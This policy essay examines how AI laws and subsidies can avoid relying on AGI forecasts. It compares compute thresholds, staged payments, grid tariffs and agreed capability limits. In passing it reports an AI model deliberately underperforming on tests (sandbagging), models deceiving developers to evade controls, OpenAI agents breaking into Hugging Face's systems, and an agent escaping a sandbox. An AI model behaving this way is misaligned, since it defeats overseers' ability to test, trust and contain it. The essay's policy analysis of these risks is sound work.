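Subsidies for AGI as such are the hardest policy to defend. The only argument that could justify them is the race with China, and that argument depends on several further assumptions about who could win and what winning would bring. A public computing centre is easier to defend when scientists already want to use it, but then the case for it doesn't depend on AGI.

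Whether it is too early to restrict AGI depends on the kind of restriction. A permanent ban on superintelligence requires both confidence about machines nobody has built and a definition a court could apply. A temporary limit on a demonstrated danger, such as running agents in a test environment that similar agents have already escaped, requires neither. Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement falls between the two. The evidence for it is growing, but the companies it would bind still hold too much of that evidence, so it makes sense to let in outside evaluators before setting the limit.

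It is hard to argue that preparing for AGI is premature. The Pentagon's AGI committee, for example, has no money to build anything and expires at the end of 2027, so Congress can let it lapse if AGI looks no closer by then.

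## How can policy avoid depending on a forecast of AGI?

At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports. If an existing law had used that term to define when it applied, lawyers could have argued that it now covered ordinary chatbots. The AGI clause in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar weakness, because people dispute what "AGI" means.

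The safety accord that six AI companies signed with Trump depends less on a forecast of AGI. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company can do all of these whether or not superintelligence is coming. Governments can also make policy less dependent on forecasts by using measurable triggers, committing public money in stages, choosing measures that help under most forecasts, and deciding in advance what evidence should make a company slow down.

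### Triggers that officials can measure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't mention AGI. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting the training into stages. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic facts about it before release and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

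New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit by an independent firm.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the same label to a model below this threshold after considering evidence such as its test results and how many businesses use it. This makes the European rule harder to evade, but developers have more trouble predicting whether it will cover their models.

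| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training calculations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or Commission decision |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its use of third parties | Developer describes its use of third parties | Yearly audit from 2028 | Commission can evaluate models |
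| Keeping the rules current | Yearly advice to the legislature | Yearly advice to the legislature | Yearly advice to the legislature | Commission can change the threshold |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California makes developers publish their disclosures about a model, while the EU has them report to regulators. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum fine for these models is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million.

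All four laws use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But compute thresholds become outdated. In 2023, only the very largest models had been trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Better methods also let developers train more capable models with less compute.

The threshold can therefore miss a capable model. Researchers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

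Training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3, the basis of the Chinese system that surprised many Americans in January 2025, uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). These figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 training calculations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and could require another law.

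Developers can also get around a compute threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers, since none of the three state definitions mentions the computing that went into the large one. The definitions also leave out the computing a model uses after training, although many models solve harder problems when given more time for each answer.

Revenue is easy to audit, but it is an even weaker guide to danger. A well-funded start-up with nothing to sell could train the most powerful model in the world without counting as a "large" developer. New York's original bill would probably have covered such a company, because the bill combined the compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version adopted California's revenue test instead. That test does spare small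 companies, which is a benefit if regulation tends to favour big ones.

Tests of what a model can do come closer to what lawmakers worry about. But the three states leave it to each large developer to define which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists among the risks it is studying. The Illinois audits will help only partly. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. The auditor also checks only whether the developer complied with the law, not whether it set its thresholds in the right place.

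An incident is the only one of these triggers that requires something to have already gone wrong, but the states define incidents very narrowly. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It can also involve a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the break-in would probably have counted only under the deception rule, because nobody was hurt and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The EU's definition is broader, since it includes serious harm to property without a billion-dollar minimum.

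A lower reporting threshold would bring in more reports, many of them trivial, but a regulator can ignore trivial reports more easily than it can find out about what goes unreported.

### Public money in stages

A government that pays in stages can stop when results disappoint. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics maker Foxconn nearly $3 billion, mostly in tax credits, for a $10 billion display factory that was supposed to employ up to 13,000 people. Foxconn had to hire and invest before it could collect most of the money. It built far less than it promised, the state refused its claim in 2020, and a year later the two sides agreed on a new deal worth up to $80 million. Local governments faced more risk because they had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes. They were fortunate that Microsoft later bought land there for data centres.

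The contract worked for the state because it rewarded what the state wanted, which was jobs. Other milestones reward the wrong thing. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres was due to expire in 2035, but in 2023 the legislature let a company keep it until 2040 if it invested $35 billion and created 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 if it invested $100 billion and created 2,500. An expiry date, or sunset clause, is supposed to make lawmakers reconsider whether a policy is worth its cost, but these extensions meant that the companies that cost the state the most in lost tax could keep the exemption longest.

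A government can also demand its money back after a company fails to deliver, but the company may be bankrupt by then. Withholding payment until delivery is safer.

Electricity regulators have done more than most subsidy programmes to make companies bear the risk of their own forecasts. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved special terms for new data centres served by AEP Ohio, which runs the power lines in and around Columbus. A new data centre that needs more than 25 megawatts has to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. A site that reserves 500 megawatts and uses only 200 would pay for 425. This obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which the site builds up to full use. The developer also has to prove that it can afford the commitment, and it has to pay an exit fee if it cancels.

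With this tariff, the commission doesn't have to decide whether AGI is coming. A developer that expects AGI can reserve as much capacity as it likes, but it has to pay for most of that capacity even if the customers never arrive.

Developers had asked AEP Ohio for more than 30 gigawatts before the new terms, and afterwards the requests fell to about 13 gigawatts. A drop like this would be expected if many of the requests came from phantom projects. But some of the requests that disappeared may have been for real projects that moved to a state with easier terms, and the totals don't show how many were of each kind.

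The Ohio tariff's 12-year contract is much shorter than the life of a power line, so other customers still carry some risk after it ends. AEP Ohio also doesn't own power plants, so the minimum payment doesn't cover the cost of building them. Virginia's regulators addressed part of this problem in November 2025. From 2027, new customers of the utility Dominion that need 25 megawatts or more will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the power-line capacity and 60% of the generating capacity they reserve.

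### An illustrative grid connection

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a grid connection for a data centre whose owner might leave before paying anything. If it leaves, the utility's other customers have to cover the cost. A guarantee from the owner or its bank would repay part of it. The loss that customers should expect on average is:

Expected loss = p × C × (1 − g)

Here p is the chance that the owner leaves, C is the cost of the connection and g is the share that the guarantee covers. These figures are invented to show how the formula works:

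| Chance that the owner leaves | Expected loss without a guarantee | With a guarantee covering 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $10 million |
| 30% | $300 million | $60 million |
| 60% | $600 million | $120 million |

Someone who expects AGI soon might choose the top row, and someone who thinks AI is a bubble might choose the bottom one. They can still agree on the guarantee, because it cuts customers' expected loss by four fifths at any probability above zero.

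The probability that a developer will leave matters again when the regulator decides how large a guarantee to demand. If that probability is 30%, a bank would need to charge at least $240 million to break even on this guarantee, and some developers would drop their projects rather than pay. Other customers lose little if those developers were likely to leave anyway, but demanding too large a guarantee will also drive away projects that would have stayed and paid for decades.

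A guarantee is also worth less if the guarantor might fail at the same time as the data centre. If the guarantor couldn't pay in a quarter of the cases where the owner left, the expected loss in the middle row would be $120 million instead of $60 million. A regulator should therefore prefer cash or a bank's guarantee to a guarantee from another AI company.

### Measures that help under most forecasts

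Some policies are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for two kinds, those that build resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) and those that reform the institutions that will have to deal with AI. The essay, published in November, announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation.

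Kapoor and his co-authors sort opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow-changing organisations. Many AI executives believe in the potential but expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The researchers think some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people recognise the bottlenecks but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make the technology fit them. The three researchers take both AI's potential and its bottlenecks seriously, and say too few people do.

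Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An executive might promise that superintelligence will cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the sceptic that trials are the bottleneck, but think the useful work starts with asking whether trials could be faster and which barriers prevent more testing by computer simulation. Faster trials would help patients even if AI stopped improving, because drugs discovered without AI also have to go through trials.

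They want resilience to become central because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. Making one company's model behave well doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who uses another company's. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet are "normal", and that it is better to think of AI the same way than as a separate species.

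One good example of resilience is a two-year contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, fixed 43 of them, and also found 18 real ones. DARPA had the finalists release their systems for anyone to use. Repairing software is worthwhile whether the next attacker is a superintelligence or an amateur. But the repairs protect people only once they are installed, and many hospitals and small utilities are slow to install them.

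The main objection is that AI could change faster than institutions can. OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2025, when it described two possible futures. In the first, AI spreads like earlier technologies, and ordinary public policy should work. In the second, superintelligence arrives at a speed people have never experienced. OpenAI thought most ordinary measures would still be worth taking in the second case, but it didn't expect typical regulation to achieve much.

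Illinois provides some evidence that a legislature can move quickly when its members agree. Its senators began turning a placeholder bill into an AI safety law on May 11, 2026, and both houses had passed it by May 29, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The House vote was 110 to 0. The governor signed it on July 6, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. But the law's audits don't begin until January 2028, almost 18 months after the signing, and the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index took less time than that.

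Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such scores predict an explosion in AI progress. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Those few rejections only reflect models that companies will soon replace, but Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could prove their view wrong. They present the tests partly as an early warning.

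Bottlenecks also slow some uses of AI much more than others. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can benefit from a new model, but a hacker needs only access to it. If attackers adopt AI in weeks and defenders take years, slow institutions make the danger worse. That is a reason to start on resilience early, but also to doubt that resilience will be enough if progress is very fast, and so to consider limits on the models themselves.

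### Limits agreed in advance

A company can promise to stop at a certain point unless it meets certain conditions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the whole industry do this. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

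Such a limit is appealing because nobody has to predict when a model will reach it. Companies that expect AGI next year can sign the same agreement as companies that expect it in 2060, and the sceptics give up nothing if they are right. Companies can also agree on conditions more easily before anyone has a finished model that would be expensive to hold back.

OpenAI already had a version for its own models. Its 2025 safety framework sets two levels for dangerous abilities. "High" means a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" means it could open up new ones. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reached the High level, but it also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Competition could therefore weaken the promise when it mattered most, which supports Altman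 and Brockman's argument for shared rules. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its agents broke out of a sandbox, and that the pause hurt it competitively.

For a common measure, OpenAI favours perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text:

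Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

At each position in a test passage, p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of ten means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity has the advantage that anyone with access to the model can calculate it. But it depends on the test passage and on how the model divides text into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both, and a model that had memorised the passage would score too well. Perplexity can also miss important improvements. Developers now make models much better at programming and mathematics by rewarding them for correct results. This training needn't make them better at predicting ordinary text and can make them worse at it. Perplexity also doesn't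 account for the tools and software around a model, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the actual danger. But Constantin notes that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair as the proposal stands, though it could become a real limit if companies or governments supplied the missing parts. OpenAI has separately asked governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop.

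Anthropic made a narrower commitment on the same day. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). An evaluator with access to the company could check whether it waited 14 days. But two weeks may be too short to find a subtle problem, and the wait ends on schedule even if someone finds one. A stronger rule would require the company to keep waiting until its model had passed specified tests. Amodei now wants the United States to write speed limits into law, which would also stop a company from dropping its promise when a rival catches up.

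### Questions for an official who cites AGI

Officials will keep citing AGI, and some of their forecasts may be right. Anyone can ask five questions to check how well supported a claim is. In her 2025 forecast, von der Leyen clearly answered only the question about the date.

1. What does the official mean by AGI, and what test would a system have to pass? "Human-level intelligence" is not enough of an answer, because researchers dispute what both intelligence and generality mean, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out.
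2. By what date does the official expect it, and how likely is it to arrive by then?
3. Where does the forecast come from, and has anyone outside the AI companies examined the evidence?
4. Who gains money, votes or authority if people believe it? This applies to warnings as well as promises.
5. What would show that the forecast was wrong, and what would happen to the policy then?
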